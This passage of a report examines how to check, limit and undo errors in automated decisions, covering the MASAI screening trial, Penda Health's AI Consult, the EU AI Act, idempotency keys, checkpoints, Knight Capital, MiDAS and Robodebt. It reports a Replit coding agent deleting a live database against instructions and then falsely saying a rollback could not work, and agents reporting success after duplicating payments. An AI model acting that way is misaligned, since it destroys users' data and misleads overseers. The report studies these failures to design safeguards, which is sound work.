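Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need both. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software sent each scan to one or two radiologists according to risk and marked suspicious findings for them, so a radiologist still read every scan.

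The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
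| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

The AI group's reading workload was 44 percent lower, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). That works out at about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers set the limit at 20 percent more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed narrowly, because the upper end of that interval was just below the limit.

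The 12 percent reduction in interval cancers that Science Media Centre Spain reports may be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer cancers with AI to 18 percent more. Non-inferiority also depends on a judgement about how large an increase is tolerable. At the control group's rate, a 20 percent increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Accepting that possibility is reasonable only because the method saves radiologists a large amount of time.

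The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. However, the published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, while the number of interval cancers was only slightly lower in the AI group, at about 82 compared with 93. Most of the increase therefore comes from cancers that would not have appeared as interval cancers during the trial. Earlier detection may have saved some of these women from worse disease, but other cancers may have grown so slowly that treatment did no good. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these cases, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

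Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, adds that the MASAI trial used one AI system and one type of machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The trial also tested the sorting and the marking together, so their separate effects are unknown.

Even so, MASAI is the strongest evidence here that people and AI can share a high-stakes task well. The radiologists in Dratsch's study did badly because 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, whereas MASAI measured the results of using a working product across tens of thousands of women. The software also selected the cases where a second human reading would be most useful, much as the claims office's verifier concentrates wrong decisions into a pile of 72.

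### When the AI checks the person

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, a model checks clinicians' decisions for mistakes rather than the reverse. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool, AI Consult, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. AI Consult used GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit and returned green for no concern, yellow for optional advice or red for a serious problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave their decision unchanged.

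Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians then rated 5,666 visits from the written records without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with the tool made 32 percent fewer errors in history-taking, 10 percent fewer in ordering tests, 16 percent fewer in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. Many errors remained, as the published figures imply that about 49 percent of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 57 percent without it.

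AI Consult was a mediocre verifier by itself. The physicians found a treatment error in 34 percent of visits where its last verdict on the treatment was green, and no treatment error in 32 percent of visits where it was red. These error rates are approximate because the physicians often disagreed with one another.

The alerts had little effect until Penda worked on how clinicians responded. At first, clinicians who could see the alerts left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same share as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent in the first month, a result compatible with no effect. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers, and the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent.

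Patients did not clearly benefit. About 60 percent did not answer a follow-up call. Among those who did, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Visits with the tool took about three minutes longer. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it, and several of the researchers worked there. Since the raters saw only the records, more thorough notes could also explain some of the improvement.

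A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patients' health more directly. It randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial could rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

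An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from this trial. It rated 92 percent of the AI's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases. So the more common problem at Penda was that clinicians did not act on good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Training staff only to be sceptical could make this worse.

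### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

Companies and officials often answer worries about automated decisions by saying that a person reviews them. For that to make a system safe, several things have to be true:

1. The reviewer has time to examine the decision.
2. The reviewer has the information needed to recognise an error.
3. The reviewer is competent to decide the case.
4. The reviewer judges independently of the model.
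5. The reviewer has the authority to overrule the model before its decision takes effect.
6. Therefore wrong decisions do not take effect.

The time reviewers have for each case is often the first thing to be cut. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals that an algorithm had prepared. Cigna disputed the reporting. An organisation can add reviewers to give each case more time, but this works only if something selects the cases well. At 20 minutes per claim, reviewing the office's 72 stopped decisions takes 24 hours of work a day, or three to four reviewers. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions would take more than 40 reviewers.

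The second premise fails when the reviewer sees only what the model saw, such as a faulty scan. But a person can open the original letter or telephone the plumber, which no rerun of the model can do. This is probably the best reason to use a human reviewer, if the procedure allows such checks.

As models improve, it becomes harder to assume that reviewers are competent to check them. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It gives two possible causes: experts override advice that is better than their own judgement, and their skills decline as they rely on AI. One reply is that a reviewer only has to beat the model on the cases that reach them. The office's reviewer did, correcting 18 decisions and making one or two worse. The decline in skills isn't inevitable either. At Penda, the share of visits in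 which the clinician's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned from being corrected.

The main objection to the fourth premise comes from the experiments on wrong advice. Hiding the model's output until the reviewer has decided keeps it from directly influencing the decision, but every case then needs a full review. It doesn't prevent errors that the model and the reviewer would both make anyway, for instance because a policy clause is confusing.

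Reviewers with formal authority to overrule a model may also have little incentive to use it, for example if overruling requires writing a paragraph and agreeing takes one click. Penda ranked its clinicians by how many red alerts they left unresolved. This reduced errors because most alerts were sound, but it would also push clinicians to comply with an unsound alert. An employer can make agreeing and overruling take equal effort, and can evaluate reviewers on cases with planted errors, where complying with a wrong output counts against them.

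The conclusion doesn't follow from the five premises unless the reviewer sees every wrong decision and never makes a mistake. At the claims office, 26 of the 33 errors that take effect never reach the reviewer.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses some of these premises by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, assessing eligibility for public benefits and pricing health insurance, but not processing ordinary claims for water damage.

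Article 14 mentions automation bias but requires only that the system enable overseers to remain aware of it. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically and still followed wrong advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but awareness was clearly not enough. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This 2-of-2 rule protects best when the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

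Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, but sets no minimum accuracy. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The system must also be resilient to errors and faults, and the article lists redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A provider therefore can't satisfy the Act by relying on a human reviewer and leaving the model unreliable.

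Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is narrower and more direct. Before a health insurer refuses a claim or a request for advance approval on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the case individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. The law makes a named doctor responsible for the refusal, and signing refusals in batches, at 1.2 seconds each, would be hard to defend.

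But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and a director may still read the model's recommendation before opening the file. Reading it first led the physicians in the experiments to make errors. The law also requires review only for refusals, which is defensible because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

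## Limiting and undoing wrong actions

Even with a verifier and a human reviewer, about 33 wrong decisions a day take effect at the claims office. The harm they do depends on how soon the office notices them and how much it can undo. Both matter more when an agent carries out a whole task, because one mistaken belief can lead to many wrong actions before anyone checks.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

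An action is reversible if the system can remove its effects completely. It is compensable if the effects remain but a second action can make up for them, as a refund does for a wrong charge. It is irreversible if neither is possible. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions in business software into the same three classes. An action can move from one class to another.

Suppose the office pays 4,000 euros instead of 400. While the payment waits in the evening queue, a clerk can delete it. Once the money reaches the claimant's account, the office needs the claimant or the bank to send 3,600 euros back. If the claimant has already withdrawn and spent it, the office may have to accept instalments or a loss. Even a full refund may not undo all the harm, since a customer who is charged twice may miss a rent payment before the refund arrives. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once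 Live?*, therefore counts a double charge as an error even if the agent later refunds it.

An email can be cancelled while it is still in the outbox. After the recipient reads it, a second email can correct a wrong amount, but nothing can undo the disclosure of another claimant's medical details.

A deletion is reversible if the office has a recent backup and has successfully restored data from it before. An untested backup may be incomplete, and the office might discover this only when it needs the data. Anything staff entered after the last backup is lost even if the backup works.

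The order of actions can also determine whether one of them does permanent damage. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where an agent must remove leaked passwords from a software project's history and recover colleagues' lost work from the same history. The agent can do both if it recovers the work first, but removing the passwords first permanently destroys the work.

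### Holding actions back

Suppose the office gives an agent 200 approved storm claims. For each one, the agent has to record the settlement, pay the claimant and email a confirmation. When it has finished, it deletes the temporary scans.

In a dry run, the agent lists every payment, email and deletion without carrying any out. A clerk might then spot a wrong plan, for example by seeing that the total is ten times the usual amount or that the deletions include original documents. But a claim may change between the dry run and the real one, and a model that rewrites its requests may not produce the ones the clerk approved. Wang and colleagues recommend tying each check to the exact version examined, so that a later change invalidates the approval.

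A staged change applies the plan to a few cases first. For example, the agent settles five claims and waits until someone confirms that the right amounts arrived. This can reveal faults that appear only in live use, such as a bank connection that reads euros as cents. It misses faults that don't affect the first five claims, such as one that affects only policies with two holders.

A delayed commit holds the agent's payments and emails in an outbox until 5 p.m. The delay gives people time to notice an error while it is still reversible. It also lets a program examine all 200 payments together and find two for the same claim, each of which looks correct by itself. The delay achieves little if nobody uses it to check, and it makes claimants wait longer.

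### When a confirmation gets lost

Suppose the agent sends a payment of 400 euros and the connection drops before the bank replies. The bank may have made the payment, may never have received the request, or may still be processing it. If the agent tries again, it may pay the claimant twice, but if it gives up, the claimant may get nothing.

Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once, which makes it safe to repeat. Setting a claim's status to "settled" is one example. Sending 400 euros twice transfers 800 euros, unless both requests carry the same identifier, called an idempotency key, which lets the bank recognize and discard the repeat.

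Sah and colleagues tested two small open models on 12 business tasks. In one version of each task, the service carried out an action but its confirmation never reached the agent. Without this fault, the agents completed 83.5 percent of trials. When the researchers added the fault to those completed trials, the success rate was 46.7 percent. Agents that simply retried the action duplicated it in 53.3 percent of trials. Adding keys to identify repeated requests lowered this only to 45.4 percent, because only three of the 12 services recognised the keys. Those three services had no duplicates.

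Stronger models usually check what happened before they retry. Li tested nine recent models on simulated services, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. The six strongest duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of trials when only the confirmation was missing, but in 56 percent when the original request was still in progress. In the second case, the models' lookup found nothing, so they sent the request again and both requests took effect.

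Li proves that lookups cannot solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost. An agent that always completes the task when a request is lost must eventually send the request again. If the original is only delayed, but for longer than the agent waits, the agent also sends it again and pays twice.

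Waiting helps when delays are short and predictable. In one experiment with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking performed every action exactly once in 84 percent of trials and took 50 simulated minutes on average. When every service accepted keys and software attached them automatically, agents succeeded in 94 percent of trials and took 1.5 minutes.

In a broader test, making keys available on every service cut the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first request or changed it for the second. The office can avoid this by having ordinary software assign one key to each payment and reuse it on every retry. It should not rely on the agent to report double payments, since agents reported success in 90 percent of the trials in which they had duplicated an action.

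Keys prevent duplicates but do not show the office whether a payment went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software just after an action had taken effect. One version used keys and kept a record of its actions, but did not compare that record with the target system after restarting. It made no duplicates but could not establish the outcome in any of 100 cases. The full version also made this comparison and passed all 300 recovery tests, but it completed actions at only about one-seventh the rate of the simplest version. Xu tested one program on single machines with a simulated target, so the slowdown could be quite different elsewhere.

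### When work is half finished

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose the agent's software crashes after marking a claim as settled but before adding its payment to the queue. If both changes belong to one transaction, the database discards the first. Transactions don't protect against bad decisions, so one with the wrong amount will go through in full. The office's database also cannot normally include the bank or a claimant's inbox in its transactions.

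Putting a key on each request does not replace a transaction. The key can stop an agent from repeating one part of a change, but it neither completes the other parts nor undoes the part already done. When Sah and colleagues interrupted multi-part changes, retries, keys and a local log of actions all failed on the tasks they tested.

For steps outside a transaction, the office can define compensating actions in advance. If the email with the settlement terms fails after the payment has gone out, the software can ask for the money back and reopen the claim. Computer scientists call a sequence of steps with such compensations a saga. A compensating action can also fail, since the claimant may refuse to return the money or the request may get lost. Deleting the scans can't be undone without a backup, so the agent should do it last.

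### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state, kept so that the system can be rolled back to it. Rolling back is useful when an agent has made so many connected changes that correcting them one by one would be harder than starting again from the checkpoint.

Zhuang and colleagues' system saves checkpoints of an agent's files and its context, the text that the model works from. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and context, then adds the note. On 82 long software tasks, the system raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 percent.

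Success fell when the system lacked any one of its three parts, to 65.9 percent if it did not restore the context, 51.2 percent if it left out the note, and 43.9 percent if it did not restore the files. The last two figures are lower than the 62.2 percent the agent achieved with no rollback, so an incomplete rollback can be worse than none.

The tests also gave agents more help than many real tasks would. After each attempt, a program reported the first unmet requirement, so the agent did not have to discover that something was wrong. The system cannot undo anything outside the agent's files, such as a payment, and the restored agent might pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback.

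Their November 2026 study of 95 failed runs helps explain why the note matters. They judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

Errors also tended to start long before they became visible. The median error began 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure appeared was 67 percent of the run's length. An agent that goes back only a few steps will therefore often restore a state that already contains the error.

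Wang and colleagues also recorded which controls could have both noticed the error and reached the affected part of the system:

| Control | Share of the 95 runs |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74 percent |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start of the task | 67 percent |
| Checking beliefs against the actual environment before acting | 43 percent |
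| Rule that ends a stalled run | 40 percent |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38 percent |
| Human review | 33 percent |
| Tests | 21 percent |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 percent |

Checkpoints come last because they do not detect errors and need something else to trigger the rollback. The LLM that annotated the runs also judged the controls, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. In 92 of the runs, the agents did not touch any shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about undoing payments or emails.

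### How often to check a long task

Checking after every step takes a lot of work, but checking rarely means that one error can waste many steps. Suppose each step has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong. The agent checks its work after every $k$ steps, and a check takes as much work as $c$ steps. If the check finds an error, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the whole segment.

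A segment is free of errors with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, so it takes $1/(1-\varepsilon)^k$ attempts on average. Each attempt costs $k+c$. Dividing by the $k$ steps completed gives the expected cost per completed step:

$$\frac{k+c}{k(1-\varepsilon)^k}$$

With a 1 percent error rate and a perfect check that costs as much as five steps, this is $(k+5)/(k \times 0.99^k)$.

| Steps between checks | Cost per completed step |
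|---|---|
| 1 | 6.06 |
| 5 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 1.53 |
| 50 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 2.87 |

The lowest cost is at 20 steps. To find the minimum in general, take the logarithm of the cost and set its derivative to zero. With $\beta = -\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, this gives $k^2 + ck = c/\beta$, and therefore

$$k^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{4c}{\beta}} - c\right)$$

The office doesn't need to know its error rate exactly, because checking every 14 to 28 steps keeps the cost within 3 percent of the minimum. For a much better agent, with an error rate of 0.1 percent, the best interval is about 68 steps, and each completed step costs 1.15.

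Zhao and colleagues, who derived this rule for language-model agents, tested it on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations. The model made an error on about 4.9 percent of steps. A program served as the perfect check, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. For these three values, the rule correctly predicted that checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would require the fewest total calls of the intervals tested.

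Real checks are sometimes wrong. If a check never passes a wrong segment but stops 20 percent of right ones, the work rises by a quarter whatever the interval between checks, so the best interval stays the same. Missed errors are more serious because they end up in the saved checkpoint. Suppose the check misses 10 percent of wrong segments and stops 5 percent of right ones. With a check every 20 steps, a 100-step task ends without an error about 89 percent of the time and takes 1.57 units of work per step. Checking every five steps raises the success rate only to about 90 percent and takes 2.20 units per step. A better verifier would help more than frequent checks, because each check still misses the same share of wrong segments. The office should also keep several old checkpoints, in case a later check reveals an error that an earlier one missed.

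The formula assumes that the agent can undo every step. Suppose step 13 of a 20-step segment is a payment. At a 1 percent error rate, the chance that something has gone wrong in the first 12 steps is 11 percent, and a check after step 20 would come too late. An extra check just before the payment takes as much work as five steps, so it is worthwhile if a wrong payment does more harm than about 44 wasted steps ($5/0.114$). If the task allows it, the agent can delay the payment until after the regular check at the end of the segment, so that no extra check is needed.

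### Spending limits and cut-offs

A spending or rate limit restricts how much an agent can do in a given time. It does not need to identify the fault, so it can limit the damage from errors that nobody anticipated. If the claims agent can make at most 20 payments an hour, of up to 5,000 euros each, and staff notice a problem within two hours, the agent can pay out at most 200,000 euros before they step in.

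Small errors can stay below the spending limit for months. A limit based on ordinary days may also block valid payments after a storm, when claimants need them most. Wrong refusals don't count toward a spending limit, so the office would need a separate limit on how many claims the agent can refuse.

An automatic cut-off stops the agent when its behaviour becomes abnormal, for example when three payments in a row go to the same account. It can act much faster than a person. It should run separately from the agent's software, so that one crash cannot disable both. Designers must also decide what happens to unfinished work, since stopping the agent after it makes a payment but before it records the payment in the database could leave the claim open and cause someone to pay it again.

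### Knight Capital's trading loss

On 1 August 2012, a fault in non-AI software caused the American trading firm Knight Capital to send a large number of unintended orders to the stock market. The primary account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before a new trading programme opened at the New York Stock Exchange, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the installation, according to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The eighth server still had a function that Knight no longer used. Engineers had earlier moved the feature that stopped the smaller orders once the customer's order was complete, and had never retested the unused function.

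Orders for the new programme activated that function when the market opened. The router could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight's systems had produced dozens of error messages beforehand, but staff did not act on them, according to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015).

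During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, returning them to an earlier state without knowing whether that state was good. This made the problem worse, because the old function then began running on those servers too.

The main missing control was a limit that could stop trading. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that blocked orders. A cut-off that compared the router's purchases with customers' orders could have acted almost immediately. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists automatic shutdown of a system that behaves abnormally among the controls for such firms.

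Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. Knight could compensate for the rest by selling shares it had bought and buying back shares it had sold, but only at market prices. It lost more than $460 million.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, wrote a series of posts on X about building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to make any changes without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted data from the live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

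Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X that this should never have been possible. An agent working on the development version of the application could change the live database. Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. Masad said the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically, and was working on a mode that would let the agent plan without making changes. Separate databases would have protected the live data even if the agent had ignored the instruction.

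A delayed commit could also have helped by holding the deletion until Lemkin approved it. A spending limit would not have stopped the deletion, because a single inexpensive command can delete a database.

After the deletion, the agent wrote that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked, but he could have lost the data if he had believed the agent. Operators should test the restore procedure themselves before giving an agent access to live data, and check the backups directly after an incident.

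## Appeals, audits and correction after the decision

When a claims office learns that a decision already in effect was wrong, it should correct the decision, find everyone else affected by the same fault, and remove the fault. An appeal corrects only the decision appealed, unless someone also uses the result to find other affected people or remove the fault.

Ten of the office's refusals each day cite a burst-pipe exclusion that the policy does not contain. Suppose one of those claimants appeals, a clerk reads the policy, and the office pays the 400 euros. The clerk has decided the appeal correctly, but the other nine claimants are still unpaid, and the model will wrongly refuse ten more people tomorrow. Over 250 working days, the fault affects 2,500 people. To help them, someone has to find out why the refusal was wrong, search past decisions for the same exclusion, and stop the model from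 citing it.

### Why complaints undercount errors

About 33 errors a day take effect at the office. Suppose half are wrongful payments, which nobody appeals, and half are wrongful refusals. If 30 percent of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 80 percent of their appeals succeed, about five of the 16 or 17 appeal and about four get their money. If the office counted its errors by successful appeals, it would find about four of the 33.

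The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is also a poor guide to the error rate, because it depends on how many rightly refused claimants appeal. Suppose the office refuses 200 claims a day, about 8 percent of them wrongly. If only 2 percent of the rightly refused claimants appeal, there are about nine appeals a day and 46 percent succeed. If 30 percent of them appeal, there are 60 appeals a day and only 7 percent succeed, although the error rate is the same.

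Successful appeals give a minimum error rate for refusals. If clerks decide appeals correctly, four successful appeals among 200 refusals mean that at least 2 percent of the refusals were wrong. The refusals that nobody appealed could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The minimum may include refusals that were wrong about the facts even though the model read the file correctly, because a claimant can win with a document that the office never had.

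### Random audits

A random audit can find errors even when no one complains. The office picks past decisions at random, and an auditor decides each case again from the original documents without seeing the model's answer. The sample has to include decisions that no check flagged, because the office's verifier passes about 930 claims a day, 26 of them wrong.

If the office audits 50 of the 930, it finds 1.4 errors on average. The probability that it finds none is

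$$\frac{\binom{904}{50}}{\binom{930}{50}} \approx 0.23$$

So the audit misses every error on about one day in four. One sample with no errors is weak evidence that errors are rare, since a sample would sometimes contain none even if there were 50 errors among the 930 claims.

Pooling the samples from 20 working days gives 1,000 audited claims and about 28 errors, enough to place the error rate between roughly 2 and 4 percent. This assumes the system stayed the same. If the provider updated the model halfway through the month, the office should analyse the two halves separately.

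An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 50 of the 930 claims come from people who wrote in a second language, and 10 of those decisions are wrong, compared with 16 of the other 880. A simple random sample of 50 claims a day would include fewer than three from the smaller group. The office could instead audit 10 claims a day from that group and 40 from the rest, which would give it 200 audited claims from the group in 20 days. To estimate the overall error rate, it must then weight each group's result by the group's true size. Without weighting, the estimate would be about 5.5 percent instead of 2.8.

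Auditors make mistakes too, which matters when wrong decisions are rare. The office's reviewer catches 75 percent of wrong decisions and changes 3 percent of right ones. If that person audited the 1,000 claims, they would mark about 50 decisions as wrong, but 29 of those would be right. A second auditor should therefore check every apparent error.

Appeals can still reveal some faults sooner than an audit. One day's sample has a 42 percent chance of including at least one of the ten burst-pipe refusals. At a 30 percent appeal rate, about three of those ten claimants would appeal, and a clerk who compared the reasons across appeals would soon see the pattern. Only an audit or some other check would reveal wrongful payments.

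### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to find and penalise benefit fraud. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the software worked.

MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The software would assign $500 to every week, so the person would appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

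The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded intentional fraud. Under the program's rules, it also recorded intentional fraud for anyone who selected "I needed the money" as their reason for claiming, even if they had denied giving false information on purpose.

Claimants thus had to prove their innocence, often without knowing that anyone had accused them. They received emails with instructions to check their online account but no mention of fraud, and MiDAS kept sending letters to addresses even after earlier mail had come back. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. The agency collected such debts from tax refunds and wages.

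Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Share reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Made by computer, no appeal | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| Started by computer, then referred to staff, no appeal | 22,589 | 44 percent |
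| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | outside the review |

Only about 7 percent of the fraud findings had gone through an appeal. The agency reversed about 70 percent of the rest, so the lack of an appeal did not show that a finding was right. In the year to September 2016, judges changed the agency's decision in 41 percent of the cases they heard. That figure covers every kind of dispute, and it would have been far too low as an estimate of the error rate for fraud findings.

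Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher error rate of 93 percent, from an early review of only some of the cases. A reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, most claimants whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud. Its examiners also reversed every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, whether or not they could establish the claimant's intent.

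Staff involvement did not prevent the errors, partly because staff could decide cases with the same decision trees as the software. Partway through the review of cases that staff had handled, the agency attributed 72 percent of the reversals to averaged wages and another 15 percent to new information from claimants (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

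An appeal did not always stop Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). Three months later, the agency declared its own findings void and returned the money.

Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August. In November the US Department of Labor found that the agency's practices had violated federal law. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review its fraud findings. It finished the review that August and began refunding more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement in a separate class action for damages, more than ten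 years after MiDAS began. About 3,200 people had joined it, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, its government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their tax records. The software spread the income in the tax records evenly over a longer period and treated any shortfall in reported income as a possible overpayment. Recipients had to explain the difference, and those who did not do so sufficiently received a debt.

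The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records the government's admission that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on income averaging. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. The judge wrote that officials should have seen the problem, because many recipients work casually or for only part of the year.

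Some of the 433,000 people whom the government pursued without a lawful basis did owe money. When officials recalculated some of the debts by other methods, the new amount was at least as large as the sum already recovered. So the figure doesn't show how many people had been paid correctly.

Before Robodebt, officials averaged income "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The new scheme made averaging the default for anyone who could not produce old payslips or other evidence.

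People won appeals at the welfare tribunal, which rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, but the department kept using it. The department also chose not to appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, according to Royal Commission findings quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the debts. A successful appeal could therefore cancel one person's debt without changing the rule or helping anyone else.

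People inside government knew of the faults from the start. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government did not stop raising debts solely from averages until November 2019. In 2020 it decided to cancel all debts that relied on averaging.

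Compensation is still incomplete. The Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission later published documents that supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026, the court approved up to A$475 million more in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Registered claimants who repaid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without submitting evidence, or seek a larger sum by documenting their losses. The court expects the last payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

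### Which lessons apply to learned models

MiDAS and Robodebt applied rules written by people rather than a model trained on data, so their reversal rates can't be used to estimate how often a language model would wrongly refuse a claim. The lessons about procedure still apply, because an organisation that treats silence as proof, collects money before it hears an appeal, or ignores the appeals it loses will do the same harm whatever software it uses.

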